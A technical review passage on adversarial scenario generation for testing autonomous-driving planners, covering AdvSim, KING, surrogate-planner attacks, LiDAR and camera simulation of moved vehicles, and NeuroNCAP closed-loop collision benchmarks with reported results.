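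On P3, Wang and colleagues report a collision rate of 28.5% for Bayesian optimisation with 75 queries and 23.3% for genetic search with 1,600. NES reached 19.1% with 400 queries, while random search and Bandit-TD reached 14.7% and 14.6% with 100 each. The 28.5% should apparently match the 32.0% in the main results, since the other planning measures are identical, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even at 28.5%, Bayesian optimisation found more collisions than genetic search did, using less than a twentieth of the queries.

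The poor results for gradient estimation are probably related to the loss, which Wang and colleagues say does not change smoothly with the perturbation. A tiny change in an actor's path can turn a near miss into a collision. AdvSim also replaces every proposal with the nearest feasible trajectory, so two slightly different proposals may lead to the same test, which makes the estimated gradient zero.

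The comparison lacks a control that draws 75 feasible trajectories at random and keeps the worst. Any method that keeps the worst of many attempts will find more collisions than a single attempt, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 8.5% to about 30% came from how the search chose trajectories rather than from how many it tried.

### Gradients through the motion model

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) included this control and also tested a different kind of search. The bicycle model is a set of simple equations, so the KING method can differentiate them to calculate how a change in steering or acceleration would move the actor, rather than estimating it from trial runs.

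The cost $\mathcal{C}$ is mainly the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest perturbed actor, and KING tries to reduce it. An actor's control value $a$ affects this cost in two ways:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{C}}{da} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial s^{\text{adv}}}\frac{ds^{\text{adv}}}{da} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial s^{\text{ego}}}\frac{ds^{\text{ego}}}{da}$$

The part with $s^{\text{adv}}$, the actor's state, is the direct path, where braking harder brings the actor closer to the ego vehicle behind it. The part with $s^{\text{ego}}$, the ego vehicle's state, is the indirect path, where the ego vehicle may brake in response. Computing the indirect path requires differentiating through the sensor simulation and the planner, which is slow and often impossible, so KING leaves it out. KING reruns the whole 20-second scene in closed loop after each update, so the ego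 vehicle still reacts, but the update doesn't account for that reaction.

Hanselmann and colleagues compared the methods in the CARLA simulator on 80 routes, with one, two or four perturbed actors. Each method had 180 seconds of GPU time per route. The planner, AIM-BEV, received the true positions of all actors as a top-down map. A search succeeded if it caused a collision without sending a perturbed actor off the road or into another perturbed actor.

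| Search method | Wang and colleagues: P3, LiDAR, open-loop | Hanselmann and colleagues: AIM-BEV, true positions, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random search | Not tested | 66.7% |
| Greedy random steps | 14.7% | 64.2% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 28.5% | 65.0% |
| Evolutionary search | 23.3% | 68.3% |
| Bandit-TD | 14.6% | 29.6% |
| Direct gradient (KING) | Not tested | 82.5% |
| Direct and indirect gradient | Not tested | 75.8% |

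KING beats the best black-box method by 14 percentage points, mostly on difficult scenes. With one perturbed actor, plain random search took slightly less time than KING to find collisions in half of the scenes. Adding the indirect path lengthened each iteration from 1.9 to 3.3 seconds, which left time for fewer iterations and lowered the success rate. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect path will matter more against planners that are better at avoiding attacks.

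The result for Bayesian optimisation is harder to reconcile with AdvSim, where it found nearly twice as many collisions as greedy random steps. In KING the two are about equal, and plain random search does just as well. The number of dimensions may explain part of the difference. KING's search sets 160 control values for a single actor, and Gaussian processes tend to struggle with that many, whereas Wang and colleagues call AdvSim's search space low-dimensional. AdvSim's ranking of the algorithms doesn't seem to hold in general.

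More complicated methods have also failed to beat random testing elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which an adversary trained by trial and error had reportedly outperformed random test generation. The advantage disappeared once they removed a confounding factor in how the original study measured collisions. A redesigned adversary did beat random testing, so learning can help, but a method's results show little until they are compared with those of random testing.

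KING also worked on TransFuser, which uses camera and LiDAR data, because the direct gradient path doesn't run through the sensor simulation. With four perturbed actors, both planners collided in at least 80% of scenes. A rule-based expert with access to the true traffic positions couldn't avoid a collision in about 20% of the scenes, so most of the planners' collisions were avoidable, at least for a driver with perfect information. These planners are now outdated, but Seyam and colleagues show that gradient-based attacks still find failures in newer ones.

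### Why more perturbed actors can mean fewer collisions

Wang and colleagues found that perturbing more actors did not steadily increase P3's collision rate. The rate was 32.0% with one perturbed actor and 33.5% with two, then fell to 30.6%, 28.4% and 26.9% with three, four and five. The traffic did become harder in other respects, as P3's plans strayed further from the human path and its forecasts of where other vehicles would be after five seconds got much worse.

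The search probably finds fewer failures with more actors because it gets harder, not because the driving gets safer. Wang and colleagues suggest that a finite sample of trajectories per actor makes it difficult to find plausible combinations. Each extra actor also adds its own set of controls to the search. Hanselmann and colleagues likewise found that evolutionary search succeeded in 75.0% of scenes with two actors and 62.5% with four, as it became harder to keep the perturbed actors on the road and away from each other. KING's success rate also fell, from 86.3% with one actor to 78.8% with four.

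Newer methods assign roles to the actors. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) allows only one vehicle to cause the collision, which makes it clear which vehicle was responsible. Up to two others support it, for example by blocking an escape route, and must not hit the ego vehicle themselves. The method caused valid collisions in 92.4% of scenes, but the ego vehicle in that test replayed its recorded path and couldn't react. The result therefore shows that the generator can produce collisions with a vehicle on a fixed path, but it is little evidence of how any driving system would perform. Against three controllers that do react, repeating the generation with feedback from failed attempts raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

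Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, use a network that has learned how traffic moves and train it to attack. To find out whether an actor $i$ contributes to a group attack $A$, they run the scene again with that actor behaving normally:

$$\Delta_i = U(A \setminus \{i\}) - U(A)$$

$U$ is the planner's score for progress and safety, so $\Delta_i$ is how much the actor lowers that score. Another term rewards the group as a whole, since an actor that is harmless alone may be dangerous together with another. To avoid enlarging the search needlessly, the program includes a second attacker only if the pair is predicted to lower the score more than the first attacker alone.

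### Scenes that defeat one system but not another

Because the search tailors each scene to one system, Wang and colleagues also ran each of the four systems on the scenes tailored to the other three. The rows show which system the search used, and the columns show which system then drove.

| Scenes found on | IL collides | NMP collides | PLT collides | P3 collides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (original scenes) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
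| IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

Scenes that AdvSim found by attacking IL are no harder for P3 than the original ones. The drop from 8.5% to 6.8% is only about seven scenes. One possible reason is that AdvSim never lets the perturbed actor hit the human's recorded path, and P3's plans stay closer to that path than IL's do.

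Scenes found on P3 transfer better to other systems. They raise PLT's collision rate by about 10 percentage points, roughly half the rise from a search on PLT itself. Wang and colleagues attribute this to P3's greater robustness, presumably because only a difficult scene makes a strong system fail. PLT also shares part of its network design with P3, which may also help. IL collides slightly more often in P3's scenes than in those found on IL itself, so the search on IL evidently missed many of its weaknesses.

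The main lesson for testers is that scenes that made one driving system fail are a poor test of its replacement. Suppose a developer tested IL, saved the scenes, and then replaced IL with P3. The collision rate on the saved scenes would fall from 25.2% to 6.8%, while a new search against P3 would produce a rate of 32.0%. P3 does drive better than IL on the original scenes, but the saved scenes greatly exaggerate the improvement because the search had targeted IL.

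A failure that doesn't recur in the other systems can still come from a real defect in one system. It may also be a fluke, since the program keeps the worst of 75 attempts and doesn't check whether the collision still happens after a small change to the actor's path. A failure shared by all four systems is more likely to come from the scene, but the scene includes the simulated LiDAR data, so the cause could be an error in the simulation.

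More recent work also finds weaknesses specific to individual planners. When Seyam and colleagues ran the same search on two planners, the attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on threats. Those on SparseDrive also included many head-on encounters and cars braking in front. However, Nie and colleagues report that their trained adversary produces interactions that transfer between planners. This might be because it learns from many scenes and so picks up behaviour that is difficult in general, whereas AdvSim starts afresh on each scene.

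### Adversaries that adapt while driving

AdvSim and KING change the perturbed actor's controls only between runs, but several newer methods replan them during each run. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a diffusion model predicts the motion of all vehicles at every time step, and guidance terms push the actor towards conflict.

This flexibility can take a lot of computation. *CrashDiffuser* needs about 15 seconds on a high-end GPU to replan one second of the actor's driving. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) is simpler. It records one drive, selects a dangerous and physically plausible path from the recording, and uses that path in a second drive, where an end-to-end planner receives generated camera images. If the planner drives differently the second time, the path may no longer be dangerous.

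Designers must also decide what information an adaptive actor may use. *RCG* (2025) lets the adversary use recordings of earlier runs but not the ego vehicle's plan for the next one. This rule seems reasonable because an actor with access to the plan could block every escape before the ego vehicle attempted it, which no human driver could do.

*Dynasto* (2026) combines learning and search. It trains an adversary to drive dangerously, then uses genetic search to find starting positions and speeds from which the adversary succeeds. It rewards only valid failures, so the adversary gets no reward for crashes that break the rules of the test. The genetic search found more failures than random starting conditions did, with a large effect size. AdvSim's comparison left out this kind of test.

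### Attacking a copy of the planner

The method of Seyam and colleagues is probably the strongest recent one covered here for end-to-end planners that use camera images. The others mostly attack planners that receive true positions, or controllers much simpler than a full driving system. Searching with camera images takes a lot of compute. The generative video model that Seyam and colleagues use needs about 1.4 GPU-hours to render one 5.4-second scene, and they estimate that a black-box search for 50 scenes would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. A reconstructed scene would probably render much faster, but a search still needs dozens of renders per scene.

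Their solution is to keep images out of the search. They copy the part of the planner that makes driving decisions, the planning head $f_{\text{head}}$, and leave its weights unchanged. A small network $A_\theta$, called an adapter, takes the true positions of the actors, the lanes and the ego vehicle's own state, $b$, and converts them into the internal features that the head normally receives from the cameras:

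$$\hat{\pi}(b) = f_{\text{head}}(A_\theta(b))$$

The copy $\hat{\pi}$ is fully differentiable and reacts to the perturbed actor much as the planner would, so the search can use the indirect path that KING left out, and it doesn't need to render images. It adjusts the actor's steering and acceleration so that the actor meets the ego vehicle's predicted path at the right moment. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, it divides attacks into 25 categories by angle and timing and keeps the closest encounter in each. It then discards any scene in which the ego vehicle, after a one-second reaction delay, has no escape that clears the attacker by 4 metres. This removes 15% of the attacks. The search for 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours, and rendering the results took another 70.

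On ordinary driving data, between 60% and 67% of the collisions the copy predicted also occurred with the real planner, and it missed more than 40% of the real planner's collisions. This is good enough to find candidates, but each must still be tested on the real planner with rendered images.

A more basic limitation is that the copy always receives the true positions, so the search can't find perception failures. Seyam and colleagues justify this by analysing DiffusionDrive's collisions in NeuroNCAP, the benchmark built from templates. The planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions. They count a vehicle as detected if the planner picked it up in at least half of the frames at distances of 5 to 35 metres, which could still include some late detections. The figure also covers only the kinds of encounter in that benchmark, so it is weak evidence about scenes like AdvSim's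 crossroads with the hidden pedestrians.

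## Changing the sensor data to match the new motion

Moving an actor changes the sensor data for the actor itself, the background it used to hide, and whatever it now hides. If a simulator moves a car without filling in the old background, the driving system receives data with a hole where the car used to be. If the simulator doesn't remove what the car now covers, the data still includes readings from objects the car should be blocking, such as a wall.

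### AdvSim's edit of a LiDAR sweep

AdvSim keeps most of each recorded sweep, which is one full turn of the LiDAR unit, and replaces only the parts that the perturbed actor affects. Wang and colleagues do this with range images. A range image is a grid with one cell per laser ray, and each cell holds the distance to the first surface the ray hit. The edit has four steps:

1. Delete every recorded point inside the actor's logged 3D box.
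2. Cast the same rays into a 3D model of the empty street and use the results to fill the gap.
3. Place a vehicle model at the new position and calculate where each ray hits it.
4. For each ray, keep the nearer of the two surfaces.

An empty cell counts as infinitely far away, so the same rule of keeping the shorter distance also fills the gap in step 2. Here are four rays from a cut-in, with invented distances in metres:

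| Ray | Recorded | After deletion | After filling | New car | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hit the car in its old position | 12.0 | Empty | 31.0 | No hit | 31.0 |
| 2. Hit the road ahead | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 3. Hit the old car, and now hits the new one | 12.4 | Empty | 31.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 4. Hit a nearby cyclist | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 6.0 |

Ray 1 now reaches a wall that the car used to hide. Ray 2 now stops at the new car instead of reaching the road behind it. Ray 4 still stops at the cyclist, who hides part of the new car.

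The method can go wrong in at least two ways. First, suppose a van stood 20 metres away, behind the old car. Ray 1 should now hit the van, but the street model contains no traffic, so the ray passes through to the wall and leaves a hole in the van. Avoiding this would mean rebuilding the van too, which Wang and colleagues don't describe.

The other problem is that pulses never return from some real surfaces. If ray 2 hits the new car and the simulator treats the pulse as lost, the car's cell is empty. The shorter distance is then the 18.0 metres to the road, so a piece of road shows through a solid car. The minimum rule alone doesn't prevent this, but a program can do so by marking the ray as blocked.

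Editing a sweep takes less computation than simulating a whole one. AdvSim keeps the ego vehicle's path fixed during its search, so it simulates the empty street once per scene and reuses the result in every trial. A closed-loop test can't do this, because once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, every ray starts from a new place and the simulator has to produce the whole sweep.

### The streets and cars of LiDARsim

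AdvSim's street and vehicle models come from *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier simulator by some of the same researchers. *LiDARsim* builds each street from about three drives along the same road. It aligns the lidar sweeps, removes the traffic and keeps at most one point in each 4-centimetre cube. It then turns each point into a small disc facing the same way as the surrounding surface.

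To model vehicles, LiDARsim collected all the points inside a car's bounding box over 25 seconds of driving. These points usually covered only part of the car, so they were mirrored from left to right. This produced a bank of more than 25,000 vehicles, including vans with trailers and cars with bikes on the roof. LiDARsim replaces a logged car with one picked at random from the vehicles that best match the logged car's size and viewing angle, so the simulated car may be a different model from the real one.

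LiDARsim also accounts for movement during a sweep, which takes about a tenth of a second. A vehicle at 25 m/s travels 2.5 metres in that time, so LiDARsim moves the sensor as it fires and updates the positions of the other vehicles 360 times per sweep.

Real sweeps have about 10% fewer points than simple ray casting produces, because some pulses don't return. Whether a pulse returns depends on the material, the distance, the angle and the individual laser. Manivasagam and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate each ray's chance of returning, and the simulator then randomly keeps or drops each ray according to that probability.

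They measured the value of these details by training vehicle detectors on 100,000 simulated sweeps and testing them on real ones. A detection counted if the detected and true boxes overlapped by at least 70% of the area they covered together. Average precision was 71.6 with the full simulator, 69.2 when it didn't simulate lost pulses, and 75.2 for a detector trained on real sweeps. Replacing the scanned cars with computer-designed ones lowered average precision to 65.9, but there were only 140 designs, so some of the drop may come from less variety.

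### A real-data detector on simulated sweeps

Manivasagam and colleagues also ran the test that matters more for AdvSim. They trained a detector only on real data, then ran it on real sweeps and on simulated versions of the same scenes. Besides average precision, they measured how often the detector had the same result for the same vehicle:

$$\kappa = \frac{|R_+ \cap S_+| + |R_- \cap S_-|}{|R_+ \cup R_-|}$$

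$R_+$ and $R_-$ are the vehicles that the detector found and missed in the real data, and $S_+$ and $S_-$ are those it found and missed in the simulated data. A value of 100% would mean that the detector found and missed the same vehicles in both.

| Overlap required | Precision, real | Precision, simulated | Same result ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.5 | 90.2 | 94.7% |
| 70% | 75.2 | 77.9 | 86.5% |

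The average scores are close, but at the stricter threshold the result differs for about 135 of every 1,000 vehicles. Mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, but not in a search that keeps the worst of 75 trials, where one wrongly missed car can determine which trial is kept. Some of the differences probably arose because the simulator had swapped in another car of similar size.

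This test is the best evidence for AdvSim's sensor data, but it covers only vehicles in their logged positions. It also used fully simulated sweeps, whereas AdvSim mixes real and simulated points. The AdvSim appendix shows edited sweeps next to the originals and describes the edited ones as realistic, but it reports no detector results on matched real and simulated data.

Simulated points probably don't explain the whole drop in NMP's detection precision in AdvSim's perturbed scenes, because precision in LiDARsim didn't fall at the same overlap threshold. But the detectors were different, and a perturbed car may be harder to simulate than one that stays where the sensors recorded it.

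### Moving a car in a camera scene

Cameras are harder to simulate than LiDAR. A LiDAR unit supplies its own light and mainly measures shape, while a camera image also depends on paint, reflections, sunlight and shadows. Keeping the nearer point has no simple equivalent for cameras, because the simulator must compute the colour of the newly exposed surface.

Camera simulators therefore rely on the separate models of background and actors described earlier. Zhao and colleagues group NeuRAD (2024) with UniSim because both use neural radiance fields. Street Gaussians (2024) instead uses one set of Gaussians for the street and another for each vehicle.

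Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, describe how a Gaussian with centre $\mu$ and shape $\Sigma$ moves with its car:

$$\mu^{W} = R\,\mu^{L} + t, \qquad \Sigma^{W} = R\,\Sigma^{L}R^{\top}$$

$L$ marks the car's own coordinates and $W$ marks those of the scene. $R$ is the car's rotation and $t$ is its position. For example, a headlamp might be 2 metres in front of the car's centre and 0.7 metres to its left. If the car is 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, 3.5 metres to the left and turned 10 degrees to the right, the headlamp is 17.1 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 3.8 metres to the left.

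The renderer then sorts all the Gaussians by depth and blends them from front to back, so a nearby car covers what is behind it without a separate merging step. The background model supplies the road that the car used to hide, provided the cameras recorded that stretch at another time. If the car was parked throughout the log, the cameras never recorded the ground underneath it, so the rendered appearance of that ground is a guess.

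Lighting takes more work because each Gaussian's colour varies with the viewing direction. Li and colleagues rotate this pattern with the car, which keeps the car's appearance consistent but also rotates the reflections of the place where it was photographed. A second step therefore estimates the local light from nearby background Gaussians and adjusts the car's colours to match. Without this step, the angular error in their lighting test rose from 6.8 to 48.5 degrees.

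Li and colleagues also compress the vehicle models to save time. In scenes with at least six vehicles, this raised the rendering speed from 12.1 to 38.5 frames per second, while image accuracy on the vehicles fell only slightly. The extra speed is useful when a search has to render dozens of versions of each scene.

### Sides of a car that the log doesn't show

Suppose the ego vehicle follows a car for a whole log. Its cameras record the back of the car and perhaps a little of each side. If a perturbed path turns the car across the road, it exposes a full side and the front, for which there are no images. The car then has holes where the model has no Gaussians, and wrong colours where no training image showed the Gaussians from that direction.

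The simplest way to fill in the unseen side of a vehicle is to mirror the side that the sensors recorded. This works fairly well for LiDAR, since most vehicles have nearly the same shape on both sides. In camera images, it can reverse lettering, duplicate a dent or put sunlight on the shaded side. Mirroring also can't produce the front of a car from its back.

Another option is to insert a car from a library. According to Zhao and colleagues, HUGSIM uses a collection of about 2,500 cars photographed from all around, while MADrive searches about 70,000 cars for a similar one. The inserted car is complete and real, but it is usually not the one in the log, and its colour or lighting may be wrong. Its bounding box also has to match its new shape, or the simulator will record collisions in the wrong place. A different but intact car may be adequate for testing whether the driving system avoids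 a car, but it is less suitable for comparing a simulated run with the original drive.

Generative models can keep the logged car and fill in its unseen sides. *Asset Harvester* (2026) does this from the few, often blurred or partly blocked views in a driving log. RECAST, by Zhao and colleagues, needs just one image. They adapted a general image-to-3D model using photographs of real cars from all sides, then trained it further on images they had deliberately degraded with blur, fog and missing parts. A generated side may look convincing but be wrong, for example showing a window where the real van has a solid panel.

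Zhao and colleagues compared generated sides with real photographs of 648 cars held out of training. RECAST scored 22.9 decibels on peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better, and *Asset Harvester* scored 19.2. The test cars came from the same photo collection as RECAST's training cars, which gives RECAST an advantage. The input photos were also much cleaner than a typical log image.

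Image-repair models, such as Difix3D+, DiffusionHarmonizer and NVIDIA's Fixer, edit the rendered image instead of the 3D model of the car. They can sharpen blurred surfaces and remove stray patches. Hu and colleagues warn that such models invent content where there is no underlying shape and can't recover sides of the car that the cameras never captured. The repaired image may also not match the LiDAR data, which still come from the unrepaired 3D model.

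Two comparisons appear to conflict on whether to generate a whole new car. Hu and colleagues held back some camera frames from 11 logs and measured how accurately each method reproduced the vehicles in those frames. Zhao and colleagues sent cars along new paths and used a Fréchet distance (lower is better) to measure how closely the rendered cars, as a group, resembled real ones.

| Vehicle model | Accuracy on held-back frames (PSNR, higher is better) | Distance from real images on new paths (lower is better) |
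|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the log | 17.05 | 193.6 |
| Reconstruction with Difix3D+ | 16.91 | Not tested |
| Whole car from *Asset Harvester* | 15.24 | 124.6 |
| Whole car from RECAST | Not tested | 124.7 |
| Selective repair by Hu and colleagues | 17.97 | Not tested |

The two studies use different reconstruction methods and logs, but their results probably disagree mainly because they test different viewpoints. Held-back frames lie on the recorded drive, so they mostly show sides of the car that the log covers well. Replacing the whole car there discards good data, and the loss of 1.8 decibels means roughly 50% more squared error. On new paths the reconstruction has little good data to begin with, and a generated car looks much more realistic. However, the second study's metric doesn't measure whether the generated car matches the one in the log.

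Hu and colleagues try to get both benefits by repairing only the weak parts. For each Gaussian $i$, they calculate how much of its contribution comes from directions that the log doesn't support:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_v w_v\,c_{i,v}\,(1-\tilde{S}_{i,v})}{\sum_v w_v\,c_{i,v}}$$

Here $v$ runs over a set of test viewpoints, and $c_{i,v}$ is how much the Gaussian contributes to the image from viewpoint $v$. The support $\tilde{S}_{i,v}$ is near 1 if the log covers that direction well and near 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_v$ is higher for viewpoints that come up in simulated encounters, such as cut-ins. Suppose a Gaussian contributes equally to two views, one with support 0.9 and weight 1, the other with support 0.1 and weight 3. Then $D_i$ is 0.7, and the method reduces the Gaussian's direction-dependent colour to 30% of its original strength.

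This score can't detect surfaces that have no Gaussians. The method fills those holes with parts of a car from *Asset Harvester* and leaves the well-recorded surfaces alone. It also uses an image-repair model, but a small network controls how much of each correction is applied. Repairing individual Gaussians and holes accounts for 0.54 of the 0.92 decibels gained in total. Selective repair looks like the best of these approaches for a partly recorded car, but Hu and colleagues provide example images rather than measurements for completely unseen sides.

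The choice of remedy can change a test's outcome. In RECAST's planner experiment, the same programmed motion led to far fewer collisions when the cars were complete.

### Shadows, lights, pedestrians and close range

Even a complete car can look wrong if it has no shadow. The dark patch under a car shows where it touches the road, and without one the car seems to float. RECAST attaches a flat black Gaussian to the underside of the car. Li and colleagues darken the road instead:

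$$c_{\text{final}} = c_{\text{ground}}\,(1 - \lambda\, I\, M)$$

$I$ is the strength of the main light, $M$ is the shape of the shadow, and $\lambda$ sets how dark the shadow can get. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the road directly under the car keeps 30% of its brightness in full sun ($I = 1$) and 79% on a dull day ($I = 0.3$). Both methods only approximate the shadow under the car. Li and colleagues list longer cast shadows and complicated reflections among the limitations of their method. The shadow of a removed parked car may also remain on the road, since the background model has no record of that spot without the shadow.

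Brake lights and turn signals are a bigger problem for a search that changes how actors drive. Hu and colleagues say that most reconstructed scenes store the lights as fixed colours, so a car can brake hard with its brake lights off. A missing turn signal may be realistic, since some drivers don't signal, but missing brake lights on a braking car are almost always an error, and they remove a warning that a camera-based planner may rely on. AdvSim largely avoids this problem because its driving systems used LiDAR.

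Hu and colleagues link the lights to each car's planned motion. The brake lights come on when the planned deceleration passes a threshold, and the turn signal starts before the car visibly moves sideways. An image editor then changes only the lamps, whose 3D positions are known. A separate vision-language model checked the results and rated the editor correct in 95.0% of cases when turning brake lights on, but in only 75.5% when turning them off. The turn signals were wrong in 19.5% of cases. The lights therefore still don't always match the motion, which matters because adding them shifted one planner's path by more than 10 centimetres in 24.3% of scenes.

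Moving parts are still difficult to simulate. A rigid car model keeps its front wheels at a fixed angle, which removes an early sign of a cut-in. The problem is much worse for pedestrians, because a rigid model would slide across the road with its legs frozen. In 2020, Manivasagam and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists to future work. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues still list pedestrians as future work, and Li and colleagues mainly cover rigid vehicles. A simulator can replay a recorded walk, but if the search makes the pedestrian hurry or stop, the leg movements no longer match the pedestrian's speed.

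Researchers have paid little separate attention to very close objects. A camera 3 metres from a car records about five times as much detail per metre of bodywork as one 15 metres away, so a model built from distant views will look blurred up close. LiDAR has a similar limit. LiDARsim arranges its rays in 2,048 columns, which puts neighbouring rays about 0.9 centimetres apart at 3 metres. Its street models have a spacing of about 4 centimetres, so below about 13 metres the sensor could pick up finer detail than the model contains. The main image-quality results from Zhao, Hu and Li and their colleagues average over all distances, so they don't measure how much worse the rendering gets in the last few metres before a collision.

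## Closed-loop collision tests in reconstructed scenes

A simulator that can draw a scene from new positions allows the ego vehicle to leave its recorded path. NeuroNCAP, the benchmark with templates for stationary, frontal and side encounters, uses this to test end-to-end planners that drive from camera images. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, describe a loop of four steps:

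1. **Render.** The simulator draws what the cameras would see from the ego vehicle's current position.
2. **Plan.** The planner turns these images, the vehicle's own motion and a command such as "turn left" into a series of waypoints for the next 3 seconds.
3. **Control.** A controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the waypoints.
4. **Move.** A bicycle model calculates where those commands take the vehicle, and the loop starts again.

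Errors can build up in this loop because each plan starts from wherever the last one left the vehicle. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested UniAD, an end-to-end planner from 2023, in closed loop and open loop. UniAD's plans strayed much further from the human driver's path when it was driving than when it planned from replayed data.

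The simulated car is probably easier to control than a real one, because it does what the controller asks without any delay.

### What happens to an attack when the ego vehicle reacts

In the earlier cut-in example, the ego vehicle can avoid the collision by braking gently after a full second. The attack may also fail because the planner was already driving more slowly. At 8 m/s instead of 10, it would close the gap at only 0.5 m/s, and the cars wouldn't touch for 11 seconds. A search against the recorded path would list this cut-in as a crash even though it would be ordinary traffic for that planner.

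Conversely, a planner can act correctly and still have a collision counted against it. Suppose the ego vehicle slows to 7.5 m/s to stay behind the actor, and a car from the log is following 12 metres behind at 10 m/s. If the simulator replays that car's recorded motion, the car will hit the back of the ego vehicle 4.8 seconds later.

One way to deal with this is to report at-fault collisions separately from all collisions, as *Senna-2* (2026) does when testing a planner in scenes made with Gaussian splatting. A collision is at-fault if an inappropriate decision by the ego vehicle caused it. This makes the score fairer, but the run still ends in a crash that a real driver behind the ego vehicle might have prevented.

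### Fixed, rule-based and learned actors

Fixed actors, like those in AdvSim, make a test easy to repeat, and if they replay the log, they move as real drivers did. But those drivers were responding to the original ego vehicle, so their motion makes less sense the further the new drive departs from the logged one.

Rule-based actors respond to the traffic around them. The most common rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap ahead $s$ and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

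$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $s^*$ the desired gap, $s_0$ the smallest acceptable gap, $T$ the time gap to the car ahead, and $b$ the comfortable braking deceleration. If the following car in the example has $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $T = 1$ s, $a_{\max} = 1$ m/s² and $b = 1.5$ m/s², its desired gap at equal speeds is 12 metres, which it has. Once the ego vehicle has slowed to 7.5 m/s, the desired gap is 22 metres, so the following car brakes at 2.6 m/s² and probably avoids the unfair collision.

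In its basic form, IDM responds only to the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so a car on a crossing road would not brake for an ego vehicle that pulled out in front of it. IDM also needs a lane map. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a simulator built from four public datasets, can therefore use IDM only in scenes from nuScenes, and ordinary actors in its other scenes drive at constant speed. Li and colleagues combine IDM with MOBIL, a lane-change rule that takes into account how much braking the change would force on other vehicles.

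Learned actors, such as those in the traffic model by Hu and colleagues, imitate recorded drivers. They can respond in more varied ways, including reacting late or badly. Their behaviour is least certain in near-collisions, which are rare in the logs.

An actor that reacts sensibly can also hide a fault in the driving system. If the ego vehicle pulls out too early and the other car brakes hard, the test records no collision. Counting near misses helps reveal such faults. *Senna-2* reports the share of clips in which the time-to-collision stays above 1 second for the whole run, and the share in which it stays above 2 seconds.

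### NeuroNCAP's scenarios and score

NeuroNCAP follows the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, which includes tests of automatic braking and steering. Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 of the 150 nuScenes validation sequences. In each scenario, they remove all moving road users, then put one back as the perturbed actor and set it on a collision course. If neither vehicle changes its speed or steering, the two collide after about 4 seconds.

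- In stationary scenarios, the actor stands in the ego vehicle's lane, possibly at an odd angle. The ego vehicle can brake or steer around it.
- In frontal scenarios, an oncoming actor has drifted into the ego vehicle's lane. Braking only softens the impact, so the ego vehicle has to steer away.
- In side scenarios, the actor crosses from a side road. The ego vehicle can brake, or speed up and steer slightly to pass in front.

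The planner receives images from shortly before the test begins, which give it some information about how things are moving. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the actor's position, angle and speed. The actor follows a fixed path. All other moving traffic is removed, so nobody can run into the ego vehicle from behind, and swerving is safer than it would be on a busy road.

Each run receives a score out of 5:

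$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{v_i}{v_r}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The impact speed $v_i$ is the two vehicles' relative speed when they collide, and $v_r$ is what it would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 10 m/s and brakes to 4 m/s before hitting it. The score is $4 \times (1 - 4/10) = 2.4$. Now suppose the other car is oncoming at 8 m/s, so $v_r$ is 18 m/s. If the ego vehicle stops completely, the other car still hits it at 8 m/s, and the score is 2.2.

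### How UniAD and VAD performed

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end planner from 2023. Both also output detected objects and forecasts of their motion. The original UniAD has a post-processing step that moves the waypoints away from space where the network predicts other road users will be. The researchers built an equivalent step for VAD and ran both planners with and without post-processing.

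For comparison, they wrote a simple braking rule that uses the detections from the same two networks. It drives at constant speed and brakes if an object is less than 2 seconds ahead and within 2 metres of the ego vehicle's line of travel. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The average gives each scenario type equal weight.

| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average | Score |
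|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no post-processing | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% | 0.73 |
| VAD, no post-processing | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% | 0.66 |
| UniAD, with post-processing | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 1.84 |
| VAD, with post-processing | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% | 2.65 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% | 2.67 |

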